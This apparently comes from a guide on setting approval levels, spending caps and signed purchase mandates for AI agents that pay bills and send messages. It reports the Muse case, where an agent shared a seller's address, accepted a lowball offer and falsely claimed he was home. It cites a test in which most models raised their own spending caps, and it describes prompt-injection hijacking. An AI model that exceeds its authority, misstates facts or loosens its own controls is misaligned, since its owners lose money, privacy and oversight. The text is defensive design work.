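Some requests need more than approval. If the approver can't judge a request from what is on the screen, the agent should only recommend. For example, a request to change a supplier's bank details looks the same whether the supplier or a fraudster sent it, but the approver can check by phoning the supplier on a known number. If the wording needs a person's judgement, the agent should only assist, because even a draft can steer its reader, as Anthropic's experiment with 50 analysts suggests.

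### Why money and messages need different rules

Money has a natural unit, so an operator can limit losses without knowing which payment will go wrong. If an agent can spend no more than $500 a month, bad payments can't send out more than that. Messages have no equivalent unit, so a limit of twenty emails a day restricts the number of bad emails but not the harm each one can do. Any one of them could contain the whole customer list.

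Payments can also be easier to undo than messages. The operator can cancel or dispute some payments, or get the money refunded. The recipient of a message has a copy as soon as it arrives, and deleting the original doesn't remove that copy. The sender may not know how many copies exist, whereas a bank can trace where a payment went.

Operators should sort payments mainly by amount, counterparty and payment rail, which software can read from the payment order. Sorting messages takes more judgement, because a person or a program has to read the text to tell whether it discloses a fact or makes a promise.

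An operator can make some messages easier to sort by writing the text in advance and leaving blanks for an order number or a date. A person then approves the template once. This works well for delivery notices, as long as the approver has considered what will go into the blanks and who will receive the messages.

Payments and messages also overlap. A message accepting an offer can cost more than most payments, and a payment to a debt adviser or a clinic can disclose a private fact to anyone who sees the statement. The operator should sort such actions by their effects, whichever tool the agent uses.

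### Ten actions at a small firm

Suppose a furniture seller with eight employees has an agent that handles its bills, orders and correspondence. The table shows one reasonable way to sort ten of the agent's actions. The dollar figures are examples, and a firm with less cash would set them lower.

| Action | What decides the level | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder paper from the usual supplier for under $100 | Small amount, known seller, returnable goods | Act alone |
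| Refund up to $30 to a customer's original card | Small amount, known recipient, no more than the customer paid | Act alone |
| Tell a customer when an order will arrive, using the courier's tracking data | One reader, who already knows about the order; no new promise | Act alone |
| Thank a reviewer for five stars, in wording that a person wrote | Public, but the text is fixed and contains no private facts | Act alone |
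| Pay a known supplier's $4,000 invoice by bank transfer | Large amount, hard to recall | Act with approval |
| Start a $25-a-month software subscription | New supplier, and payments continue until someone cancels | Act with approval |
| Offer a discount to a wholesale buyer | Commits the firm now and affects later negotiations | Act with approval |
| Answer a one-star review about a broken delivery | Public, and might admit fault or promise a refund | Act with approval |
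| Change a supplier's bank details | Redirects every later payment, and needs a phone call to verify | Recommend |
| Reply to a journalist | Unlimited audience, quotable, and impossible to withdraw reliably | Assist |

Some of these placements are debatable. Under Stripe's defaults, for instance, even the $30 refund would need approval. That would add little work at a firm that rarely gives refunds, but at one that gives thirty a day, the approver would soon be clicking without reading.

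The operator should also estimate how many requests the list will produce. Suppose that in a month the firm receives twelve large invoices and three angry reviews, considers two discounts and starts one subscription. That makes 18 requests, fewer than one per working day, so the owner can read each one properly. If the firm also required approval for its 40 delivery updates per working day, those 18 requests would be mixed in with about 840 others.

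### The Muse marketplace case

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. Most of what follows comes from his account, supported by screenshots he posted. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* cautions that neither his account nor the screenshots independently explain why the agent acted as it did.

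Robb had listed a keyboard for CA$15. According to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, he said that Muse had given people his address and agreed to "a lowball price", and that he found out only late that night. NDTV Profit describes screenshots that include a message from Muse saying the buyer reached Robb's building at about 9:15 pm. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account told the buyer "Yep I'm here!", though Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent an apology in Robb's name.

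At first, Robb objected that he had never approved any of this. A later Los Angeles Times report, *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), adds that he had granted "always allow" permissions when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, but still expected it to check with him before accepting offers or sharing his address. *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that the permission covered automatic messages to buyers, which followed a template containing a pickup address Robb had entered himself. Meta said its review found no breach of the privacy settings. Robb said the company also promised to explain the permission's scope more clearly.

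If these accounts are right, a single standing permission covered several actions that need different levels of approval. Muse could safely have told buyers that the keyboard was still for sale without asking for approval. With a firm minimum and only CA$15 at stake, it could also have agreed on a price without approval, but something outside the agent would have had to enforce the minimum. On another of Robb's listings, Muse appeared to suggest that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, an error that Meta acknowledged to the Associated Press.

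Sharing the address needed Robb's approval because the buyer was a stranger, the address was private, and Robb couldn't take it back once the buyer had it. Agreeing to a pickup also needed approval, because it committed Robb to being at home at a particular time. "Yep I'm here!" was a claim about Robb's whereabouts that Muse later admitted it couldn't verify. Asking Robb to approve that reply would have made little sense, since he could have answered the buyer himself. The agent should have assisted by telling him that someone was at the door.

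A spending threshold would not have caught any of the problems with the keyboard sale. Robb seems to have thought he was allowing routine messages, but the permission applied to the channel and everything the template sent through it. An operator can avoid this by reading the template's full text, with the blanks filled in, before choosing "always allow".

Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps. That stops new actions, but Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen. Even an agent that only assists can pose a privacy risk, so an operator should limit what it can read as well as what it can do.

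### Three positions on how much autonomy to allow

Sorting actions this way assumes that some are safe to delegate completely. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people increase with the amount of control a user gives up. Its strongest argument is that one failure can lead to others. A language model can produce false information that looks correct, and an agent may act on it several times before anyone notices. An attacker can also hijack an agent to send out confidential information, then use it to damage the user's finances or reputation and to find more victims. Both problems get worse when people trust the agent too much to check it.

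The paper's position is narrower than its title may suggest. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance, and they think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risks and benefits. An agent that can only reorder paper through a shop's fixed ordering function is not fully autonomous by this definition, even if nobody approves the orders. A general-purpose agent that can write and run any program on a computer where the firm's bank token is stored comes much closer, even if its operator only asks it to buy paper. For a small firm, the argument is a good reason to keep payment credentials away from agents that can run arbitrary code, but the firm still has to decide which payments need approval.

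A second group would require more human approval as risk rises. The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends human decisions at defined points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with requirements that can relax as an agent proves reliable. Gong applies the same idea to finance, writing that oversight should be "risk-tiered rather than absolute". An agent could make a small payment for data from an approved provider without asking. It would need a person's approval for a new counterparty or a high-impact trade, and would lose its authority, at least temporarily, after a severe anomaly. Gong's best argument is that these agents are valuable because they widen the range of actions people can safely delegate. Requiring approval for every action wastes most of that value, but removing approval altogether exposes the firm to losses that no saving in time would justify.

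The weakness of this approach is that someone has to judge the risk in advance. Robb could have sorted his marketplace messages, but he made one choice on a setup screen and seems to have misunderstood it. Gong also proposes that the agent escalate when its confidence is low. This helps only when the agent recognises that it is unsure. Gong notes that an attacker can manipulate an agent into appearing certain, so very high confidence in an ambiguous situation may also deserve review.

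The third position would make automated review the default, with people seeing only what the reviewer passes on to them. Claude Code's auto mode and Meta's Muse are already built this way. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate system called Sentinel, which decides whether to allow an action Muse suggests, block it or send it to the user for approval. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Meta also says Muse needs approval for sensitive actions such as sending mail or completing a purchase.

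The case for automated review starts from approval fatigue. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, considers this fatigue natural in people who use an agent to avoid busywork, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats it as an open question for any agent whose user acts mainly as an approver. An automated reviewer can examine the thousandth action as closely as the first, at any hour. It may still miss harmful actions, and how often it does matters for the design of approval requests.

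But a reviewer that checks actions against the user's permissions will repeat any mistake in those permissions. If Sentinel compared the message containing Robb's address with what he had formally allowed, it had no reason to block the message. A reviewer could instead judge whether a stranger should get a home address, but it would need a rule about disclosure, and somebody would have to decide that rule. Automated review therefore still needs the sorting that the second position recommends.

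For payments and messages, requiring more approval as the risk rises is the better starting point, because it keeps a person involved where mistakes are expensive or permanent. Automated review is most useful for actions an agent takes alone, since nobody would otherwise look at them until later, and least useful when the decision depends on something only the operator knows, such as whether he is at home.

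## Setting spending limits

When an agent buys things on its own, people review the purchases only later, so the operator needs to know how much the agent could lose before then. Spending limits cap that loss without requiring the operator to predict what will go wrong. Each kind of limit stops a different failure, so most agents need several.

| Limit | Failure it stops | What still gets through |
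|---|---|---|
| Per purchase | One huge payment, such as $4,500 for a $45 item | The same small purchase, repeated |
| Per day, week or month | A loop that keeps buying | Wasteful purchases that stay under the limit every time |
| Number of purchases | A second charge after the agent has bought what it needed | A single purchase of the wrong thing |
| Merchant category | Spending at kinds of business the task doesn't involve | The wrong goods from the right kind of shop |
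| Named payee | Payment to a stranger | Ordering too much from a known supplier |
| Expiry date | New purchases after the task has ended | Anything before that date, and some subscriptions after it |
| Prefunded balance | Any loss larger than the money in the account | Loss of the entire balance |

Providers differ in when their limits reset. Under Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, daily limits reset at midnight UTC, which is early evening in New York. An agent with a $200 daily limit could spend $200 five minutes before the reset and another $200 five minutes after it. MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, for a cryptocurrency wallet that agents can use, avoids this by counting all the money that left the wallet in the previous 24 hours. For a one-off task, a limit that never resets is safer than either. The card platform Fluz recommends a lifetime limit in *Create Single Use Virtual Cards*,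 because a daily or monthly limit would let the card spend again if somebody unlocked it.

Merchant categories classify the seller rather than the goods, so an agent limited to office suppliers can still buy the wrong printer. A Stripe limit on one category also doesn't block purchases in the others. Stripe applies its default limit of $500 a day only to cards that have no limit of their own, so an operator who sets only a $40 weekly limit on fast food may remove the default limit on everything else. The operator should also list the allowed categories.

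Limiting a card to a named payee is more precise, but Stripe so far offers this only as a private preview. Circle lets the owner of a stablecoin wallet restrict payments to chosen addresses. Stablecoins are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar.

A card's expiry date should match the task. Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents* suggests an hour for a single order of office supplies and a year for a monthly software subscription. But expiry may not end a subscription, because Stripe, according to its *Issuing authorizations*, permits recurring charges on expired cards until someone cancels the card or deactivates the cardholder.

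A prefunded balance is the simplest limit. Freshfields describes "AI wallets" that hold a capped budget and let the agent spend it without approval of each transaction. The cap disappears if the operator turns on automatic top-ups.

### One purchase, from checkout to settlement

Suppose an agent is about to buy a $45 printer cartridge with a Stripe card. The card allows up to $50 per purchase and $200 per day, the account behind it holds $1,000, and the agent has already spent $120 today.

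1. The shop asks for $45, and the card network passes the request to Stripe.
2. Stripe checks that the account has enough money, that the card is active and that the spending limits allow the purchase. They do, because $45 is below $50 and the day's total would be $165.
3. If the operator has set up a server for the purpose, Stripe asks it for a decision. The server can check whether the shop's name fits the agent's task, or whether the agent has made an unusual number of purchases in the last few minutes. If there is no such server, Stripe approves.
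4. Stripe sends the answer back through the network and sets $45 of the balance aside.
5. The shop collects the money, usually within a day or two.

If the agent tried to buy a second cartridge, Stripe would decline at step 2, because the day's total would reach $210.

The operator's server has two seconds to answer at step 3. A person can't read a request that fast, so this step can't be used for human approval. If the server doesn't answer in time, Stripe applies the default the operator chose beforehand. That default should be to decline, because otherwise Stripe will approve everything that passed step 2 whenever the server is down.

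Spending can still exceed a limit after a purchase has passed all these checks. The shop may collect more than Stripe approved, for instance because of a tip or a later fee. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* gives the example of a $75 approval that settles at $92. Stripe's spending totals can also lag by up to 30 seconds, so an agent that buys very quickly might exceed its daily limit.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, closes that last gap by reserving money as part of the check. Say $60 of the day's budget is left and two $50 requests arrive together. If the system checks both before recording either, both pass. Under *AESP*, the system checks the first request and reserves its $50 in a single step, so only $10 is left when it checks the second.

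Limits on the number of purchases can also be exceeded. Under Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*, an operator can have Stripe cancel a card after its first payment. But some businesses charge cards without first requesting authorization, and network rules require Stripe to process those charges even on a cancelled card. The operator then has to dispute the charge.

### The largest loss before anyone notices

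An operator can work out the worst case from three numbers:

- *B*, the balance when the error starts, with no top-ups
- *C*, the daily cap
- *D*, the number of calendar days on which the error is active before someone stops it, counting part of a day as a whole one

The agent can't spend more than *C* on any day, so over *D* days it can't spend more than *C × D*. It also can't spend more than *B*. The largest possible loss is therefore the smaller of the two:

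*largest loss = min(B, C × D)*

Suppose an agent has a $50 purchase cap, a $200 daily cap and a $1,000 balance. Something goes wrong at 6 pm on Friday, and the owner finds out at 8 am on Monday. The error lasts 62 hours but touches four calendar days, so the loss is at most $800, which is less than the balance. Multiplying the daily cap by two and a half days would give about $500, which is too low because the agent gets a full day's allowance on Friday evening and another on Monday morning.

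Without the daily cap, an agent stuck in a loop that buys once a minute would empty the $1,000 account in twenty $50 purchases, by 6:20 on Friday evening. The purchase cap isn't in the formula because it only affects how many purchases the agent needs to spend the money, though it does prevent a single $200 mistake.

A rolling 24-hour limit of $200 lowers the maximum loss over the same weekend to $600, because three 24-hour periods cover all 62 hours.

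The firm can also use the formula to work out a daily cap from the most it can afford to lose. If that is $300 over a weekend, the cap should be $75. Alternatively, the firm can limit the loss by checking sooner. If someone looks at the card's transactions at noon on Saturday and stops the agent, the error affects only two calendar days and costs at most $400. If nobody looks until Tuesday after a long weekend, the daily cap allows $1,000 in spending and no longer protects any of the balance.

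Monthly caps work the same way, so a weekend that includes the first of the month can use up two months' allowance.

The result holds only if *B* and *C* cover every way the agent can pay. Three cards, each capped at $200 a day, allow $600 a day in total unless the provider also caps their combined spending. Stripe can do this with a cardholder limit, which applies across all of that person's or company's cards. If the agent also has a token for bank transfers, a card limit does not restrict those transfers. The operator should leave some margin for tips, late fees and the delay in Stripe's totals. Refunds and chargebacks may recover some of the money later, but it is safer to plan without them.

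### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

A limit reduces the loss only if reaching it stops the next payment. The US stockbroker Knight Capital had a limit that didn't stop its trading, and it lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trades on 1 August 2012, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

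Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. In the days before the loss, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still had code that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The old code no longer counted the shares it had already bought or sold, so it kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades.

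The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so a person watching it had to know them already. On a busy morning it also ran late and gave wrong figures. Senior staff noticed the large positions when the market opened but couldn't quickly find their source, and the router kept trading while they looked. In one attempt at a fix, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made them fail in the same way as the eighth.

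Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but these checks couldn't catch the bad orders because the router itself was creating them. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate control at the last point before orders left for the market, such as one that compared the orders coming out of the router with those going in.

The router followed fixed rules and traded far faster than an agent could shop with a card, so the size of the loss doesn't show how much a small firm could lose. Where the check was missing is more relevant. If an agent receives 12 invoices totalling $18,000, separate software can refuse a thirteenth payment, or any payment that would take the total above $18,000. The software has to check each payment after the agent prepares it, because an agent that misreads an invoice may also miscount what it has paid.

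### Who enforces the limit and who may raise it

An agent told never to spend more than $200 a day can still overspend if it misunderstands the instruction or an attacker persuades it to do something else. A check in the operator's software is better, but it fails if the software has a bug or the agent can edit it. The payment provider is best placed to enforce a limit, since no money moves unless the provider moves it. Circle, for instance, rejects any request above the wallet's limit and applies a default of 100 USDC (about $100) a month if the owner hasn't set one.

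For the same reason, an agent should have its own card or account. If it uses the owner's card, the bank will apply the owner's limits and may not know that an agent is spending. Executives at some large US banks consider it difficult or impossible to spot AI agents using customers' cards, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*. Fraud detection is a poor substitute for a limit. Freshfields point out that many systems raise an alert when payment requests arrive in quick succession, but an agent working properly can also send requests that quickly.

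The provider's enforcement does little if the agent can change the limit. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which nine of ten AI models raised their own spending cap in at least one run. The owner should therefore have to confirm any increase through a channel the agent can't use, such as an app on a phone it can't control. The owner can find one by listing every account and device the agent can reach and choosing something that isn't on the list.

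Providers differ in how much responsibility for spending limits they leave to the operator. Mercury lets only a person using its app raise the limit on an agent card. With Stripe, a program with the right key can change a card's limits at any time, and Stripe suggests loosening them when someone approves more budget, or removing them for trusted agents. An operator who uses Stripe should make sure the agent's own key can't update cards.

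An agent could loosen its spending limit by raising the dollar figure, but adding money to a prefunded account, approving a new payee, postponing an expiry date, unfreezing a card or creating another one would have the same effect. *AESP* covers all these cases by requiring a person to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions, with a fingerprint or similar check for the most serious changes. The owner can safely let the agent narrow its own permissions, for example by freezing its card.

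Some limits can't be raised, even by the card's owner. Under Airwallex's *Authorization controls*, whoever creates a card must choose between single and multiple use, and can't change this later. An owner who wants to make a second purchase after using a single-use card has to issue another card, which takes a little longer but leaves no setting for an agent to alter.

### Limits that are too low

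A lower limit always reduces the worst-case loss, but owners are unlikely to keep one that repeatedly blocks ordinary purchases. In *APEX* (2026), a study of agents that pay for access to online services, a spending policy cut total spending by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded. The paper attributes the low success rate to deliberate blocking of requests that would have exceeded the budget. The policy worked as a security measure, but an owner whose agent failed at nearly half of what it tried would probably raise the limit within days, whether or not the blocked purchases were worth making.

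Even a limit that exactly matches the price can be too low. Spendesk, which provides company cards, warns that a payment may fail because the shop first ran a small test charge that used up part of the card's budget. It advises customers to request a new card with a slightly higher budget. That is sensible for one purchase, but someone who has run into this several times may start asking for a limit of double the price to be safe.

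People often have to reconsider a spending limit at a bad moment, when they are trying to complete a purchase. MetaMask, for example, prompts the user to set the limit again whenever a transaction would exceed it. The easiest way to avoid another interruption is to choose a much higher limit. No study has measured how often people do this with agents' spending limits, but programmers' habit of turning off permission prompts suggests that it will be common.

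An operator can reduce the pressure by basing the limits on past purchases. If the firm's routine orders over the last three months ranged from $8 to $44, a $50 purchase cap will rarely block one. The operator also needs to check the daily cap against the worst-case calculation. A $75 cap would keep the weekend's loss to $300 but allow only one $44 order a day. If the firm often places two, it would do better to keep a higher cap and have someone check the card on Saturdays.

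For an unusual purchase, a separate single-use card is safer than raising the limit on the main card, because nobody has to remember to lower the limit again. A temporary increase with a set end date is the next best choice. The operator should also check how the provider handles overlapping rules. Stripe applies the strictest limit, but *AESP* allows a payment if any one of the agent's active policies permits it, so a looser temporary policy that someone forgot to end would override the strict permanent one.

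### What limits miss

An agent can obey every limit on its card and still buy something it had no authority to buy, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out. A limit checks the amount of each payment but not what the firm commits to by making it.

Small purchases can add up to a large commitment. Suppose the furniture seller's agent buys ten $20 add-ons from one software company over two months, for tasks such as editing photos, tracking stock and scheduling deliveries. No single payment comes near a limit. But the firm's records are now all in the software company's format, and moving them would take weeks, so the firm depends on this supplier without anyone having decided that it should. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks argues that controls on individual payments can't deal with this, because ten permitted purchases may together create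 overlapping contracts, spread sensitive data across several services or set a precedent for later deals. A bank checks whether a payment is allowed, but it can't see what else the firm has signed. Thoughtworks gives no figures on how often this happens, though its argument doesn't depend on frequency.

Subscriptions are a more common version of the problem. A free trial may begin with a check that the card is valid, which takes no money. By default, Stripe approves any of these checks that pass basic security tests. A spending limit can't block a sign-up that costs nothing. If the service then charges $45 a month, every payment fits under a $50 purchase cap, even if the contract commits the customer to at least a year, or at least $540.

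The operator can apply the purchase cap to a subscription's full minimum cost instead of its first payment. Under that rule, the $45 subscription counts as a $540 purchase and needs approval. Somebody has to read the terms to find that figure, and the agent may get it wrong, so requiring approval for anything that renews is simpler. The operator can also give each subscription its own card, with a monthly limit just above the price. The card will then decline the charge after a large price rise, and the owner can cancel one service without disturbing the rest. Cancelling the card stops future charges but doesn't necessarily end the contract, and the firm may still owe the money.

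Other purchases are cheap but can do serious harm. An agent might pay $10 for an online file converter and then upload the firm's customer list to it. It might pay a courier $18 to deliver a $2,000 table to a customer's old address. A spending limit low enough to stop these purchases would block nearly all others too. The operator has to sort them as it sorts messages, by what they disclose and whether anyone can undo them.

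Accumulated commitments are easier to see if the monthly review groups purchases by supplier. Ten $20 charges that look unrelated in a list ordered by date can all come from one company that now handles most of the firm's records. The reviewer can also note each contract's renewal date and what data the supplier holds. Even so, the reviewer will find a commitment only after it has begun to form. Signed conditions on a purchase could rule out some commitments, such as anything that renews automatically, but only if the owner thinks of them in advance.

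## Authorising purchases in advance

Online shoppers normally approve a purchase by looking over the finished basket and clicking "buy". An agent that buys while its owner is asleep can't wait for that click. The owner can instead sign a mandate beforehand that sets conditions for the purchase, and the companies involved in the sale can check the basket against them. Unlike a spending limit, a mandate can specify the goods as well as the amount.

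Google launched a public design for such mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Its first version, described in AP2's *Life of a Transaction*, used an intent mandate for the buyer's goal and a cart mandate for a finished basket. The current version, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, instead uses a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate, which covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each mandate is *open* while it only sets conditions, and *closed* once it applies to a specific basket.

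### Who takes part

AP2 has five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the goods, fills the basket and makes the purchase.
- The merchant sells the goods.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the buyer's payment details.
- The merchant payment processor takes the payment for the merchant.
- The trusted surface is the screen where the buyer reads a mandate and approves it.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. The trusted surface and every check of a mandate must run on ordinary code with no language model.

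The records rely on two standard cryptographic tools, digital signatures and hashes. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check with a matching public key. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if the document changes. A mandate that contains a basket's hash therefore applies only to that basket.

### When the buyer is present

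AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out a purchase in which the buyer approves the finished basket:

1. The buyer tells the agent what she wants, and the agent fills a basket at the merchant's shop.
2. The merchant writes up the basket with its prices, signs it and asks for a mandate.
3. The agent picks one of the buyer's payment methods from the credential provider. It then drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, both containing the hash of the merchant's signed basket.
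4. The trusted surface shows the buyer what the mandates contain. She confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both with her key.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current basket and starts the payment.
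7. The processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to this basket.
8. The processor and the merchant each issue a signed receipt.

If the merchant raised the price from $280 to $310 after step 4, the hash would no longer match, and the buyer's payment mandate would still cover only $280. But an ordinary web checkout also shows the buyer a final price before she pays. AP2 says a traditional checkout can often replace this whole flow, so mandates matter most when nobody is present to check the final price.

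### When the buyer is absent

The buyer now signs before the basket exists:

1. The buyer describes the task. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, which list the conditions.
2. The trusted surface shows her the conditions, and signs both mandates with her key once she confirms. Both include the agent's public key, so another agent that stole them couldn't use them. The payment mandate also contains the hash of the checkout mandate. The buyer leaves.
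3. The agent finds the goods and fills a basket, which the merchant signs.
4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this basket, and signs them with its own key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider. If the payment meets the buyer's conditions, the provider issues a token.
6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the merchant. If the basket meets the buyer's conditions, the merchant starts the payment.
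7. The processor checks the payment mandates and their links to the basket, and the receipts follow as before.

A merchant or credential provider that can't tell whether a purchase meets a condition can return an `unresolved_constraint` error. The buyer may then come back and approve the finished basket herself.

| Record | Who writes it | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priced basket | Merchant | Merchant | Merchant, by comparing hashes |
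| Open checkout mandate | Agent | Buyer | Merchant |
| Open payment mandate | Agent | Buyer | Credential provider, processor and sometimes the card network |
| Closed checkout mandate | Agent | Buyer if present, otherwise the agent | Merchant |
| Closed payment mandate | Agent | Buyer if present, otherwise the agent | Credential provider, processor and sometimes the card network |
| Checkout receipt | Merchant | Merchant | Anyone examining a dispute |
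| Payment receipt | Processor, or the credential provider if it refuses | Whoever wrote it | Anyone examining a dispute |

"Buyer" in the third column needs a qualification, because AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer gives the buyer a digital credential, and the buyer's key signs the mandate. In the other, the company that supplies the agent signs with its key, and merchants trust that company to have obtained the buyer's consent. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but the signature is then only as reliable as the company's approval screen and its protection of the key.

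One company may also play several or all of the five roles. A company that supplied the agent, the approval screen and the wallet would be checking its own agent's payments, and the merchant might be the only outsider looking at the basket. A firm choosing such a service should find out who performs each check.

### Two concert tickets by Friday

Suppose a buyer tells her agent, "Get two tickets for Saturday's concert, at most $150 each, by Friday." The agent has to use the fields in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* to turn this into conditions that software can check.

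| What the buyer wants | Condition in the mandate | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets for this concert | `checkout.line_items`, with the item numbers for balcony and main-floor tickets | Merchant |
| Two of them | Quantity 2 in the same condition | Merchant |
| A seller she trusts | `checkout.allowed_merchants` and `payment.allowed_payees`, both naming the concert hall's box office | Merchant for the first, credential provider for the second |
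| At most $150 each | `payment.amount_range`, in US dollars, with a maximum of 30000 cents | Credential provider |
| By Friday | `exp`, the expiry time, set to Friday at 11:59 pm in both mandates | Merchant and credential provider |

Another condition, `payment.reference`, ties the payment mandate to the checkout mandate, so the agent can't spend the $300 on something else.

The item condition requires the basket to contain exactly two matching tickets, so the agent can't buy three cheap ones or add a programme. The price condition is looser than what the buyer asked for. None of AP2's defined conditions caps the price of each item, so "$150 each" has become "$300 in total". A $90 balcony ticket and a $210 main-floor ticket would pass, even though the buyer set a limit of $150 per ticket. The mandate also only partly captures "by Friday", because its expiry time stops the agent from using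 it on Saturday but doesn't require the tickets to arrive by Friday.

The agent drafts these conditions itself, so the buyer can catch a bad translation only by reading the approval screen. A developer can also get the amounts wrong, because AP2 is unclear about units. It defines the maximum in `payment.amount_range` in cents, but its example shows 100.50. It gives no unit for `payment.budget`, which caps the total when an agent buys repeatedly, and the example is 1000.00. If a developer entered a $300 budget as 30000 and the credential provider read the figure as dollars, the buyer would have authorised $30,000. The screen should show an amount with a currency sign, computed from the figure that the provider will use.

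Now suppose the box office releases main-floor tickets at $160, and the agent puts two in the basket. The agent's closed payment mandate is for 32000 cents, over the maximum of 30000. The credential provider must refuse it and return a signed receipt with an error, so the agent never gets a token. A manipulated agent might write 30000 instead, but that would authorise only $300 for a $320 basket, and the processor has to check that the payment credential fits the basket.

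On Thursday evening the agent finds two main-floor tickets at $145 each. The total is $290, the item numbers match, the seller is the box office, and the mandates haven't expired, so every check passes and the agent buys the tickets. The buyer was going with a friend and assumed they would sit together, but the seats are 14 rows apart because the box office uses one item number for the whole main floor.

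### What the signatures prove

In a dispute over those seats, the records would be strong evidence that the buyer signed the conditions, the box office offered those two tickets at $145 each, the agent accepted them, and the processor took $290. Anyone with the mandates and receipts can recompute the hashes to check that nobody has altered them. Whether the buyer must keep the tickets depends on the law and the card network's rules, and AP2 leaves the handling of disputes to others.

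The records don't prove that the purchase was good for the buyer. Proving that would require knowing what she wanted, including things she never thought to mention, and comparing these tickets with the others on sale. AP2 has no check for either. Its documentation is too optimistic in citing the buyer's signed proof of intent as what prevents an agent from "hallucinating" an incorrect purchase. The signature stops a purchase that breaks one of her conditions, but not a mistaken purchase that meets them all. AP2's security page makes the more defensible claim that conditions limit how bad the agent's choice can be.

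The tighter the buyer's spending limit, the less an attacker can make the agent waste. If the buyer wanted two tickets, set a maximum of $300, and suitable tickets cost $90 each, an attacker who steered the agent to the most expensive tickets allowed could make it waste $120. A $200 maximum would reduce the possible waste to $20, but the agent would then buy nothing if the price rose to $110 per ticket.

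Facts can also change after the buyer signs. An individual draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, notes that a mandate to buy a financial asset doesn't show whether the market is open at the time of purchase, or whether the account still meets the conditions under which the owner signed. The draft proposes extra conditions to cover such facts. Similarly, if the concert were rescheduled on Thursday afternoon and moved to Sunday, the item number might stay the same and the mandate would still be valid.

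AP2 lets developers define new conditions, such as a maximum price per ticket or a requirement for adjacent seats. Software that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed. This is the safe choice, since ignoring the condition would let the agent buy things the buyer had ruled out. The drawback is that the agent can't complete an unattended purchase from a shop that hasn't adopted the new condition.

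AP2 has no ready-made condition even for the furniture seller's wish to avoid subscriptions that renew automatically. The closest one, `payment.agent_recurrence`, limits how often the agent may reuse a mandate, but it doesn't indicate whether the merchant's contract will renew. The owner could avoid the problem by listing only the item numbers of products she knows are one-off purchases.

A mandate also doesn't reliably prevent a second purchase. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt. It recommends that ordinary code guard the agent's signing key and enforce this rule. Credential providers, card networks and processors may reject overlapping purchases, but they don't have to. If the code failed and none of them rejected the second purchase, the agent could buy two pairs of tickets and spend $600 under a $300 mandate.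 The owner therefore still needs a numerical cap on the card or account.

Signed conditions suit purchases that a buyer can describe completely by item number, quantity, seller and price, such as reordering a known brand of paper. AP2 advises giving a mandate the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the task, and the mandates in its examples last one hour. When the choice depends on taste, or on details like where the seats are, it is better for the buyer to let the agent find the goods and then approve the basket herself. Tickets may sell out before she looks at her phone, so a buyer who would rather have bad seats than none can reasonably sign in advance.

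AP2's authorisation model could in principle cover actions other than payments, such as posting from one account until Friday. But ordinary code could check only the account and the date, so mandates would be much less useful for publishing than for buying.

### Visa, Mastercard and x402

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. *Protocol Deep Dive*, an unsigned online analysis, describes it as a way to check that an agent is authentic, using signatures on web requests between servers. This check would let the box office tell a recognised shopping agent from an impostor, but not whether the buyer wanted two tickets or ten. This account is second-hand, and Visa may verify the buyer's instructions elsewhere in its network.

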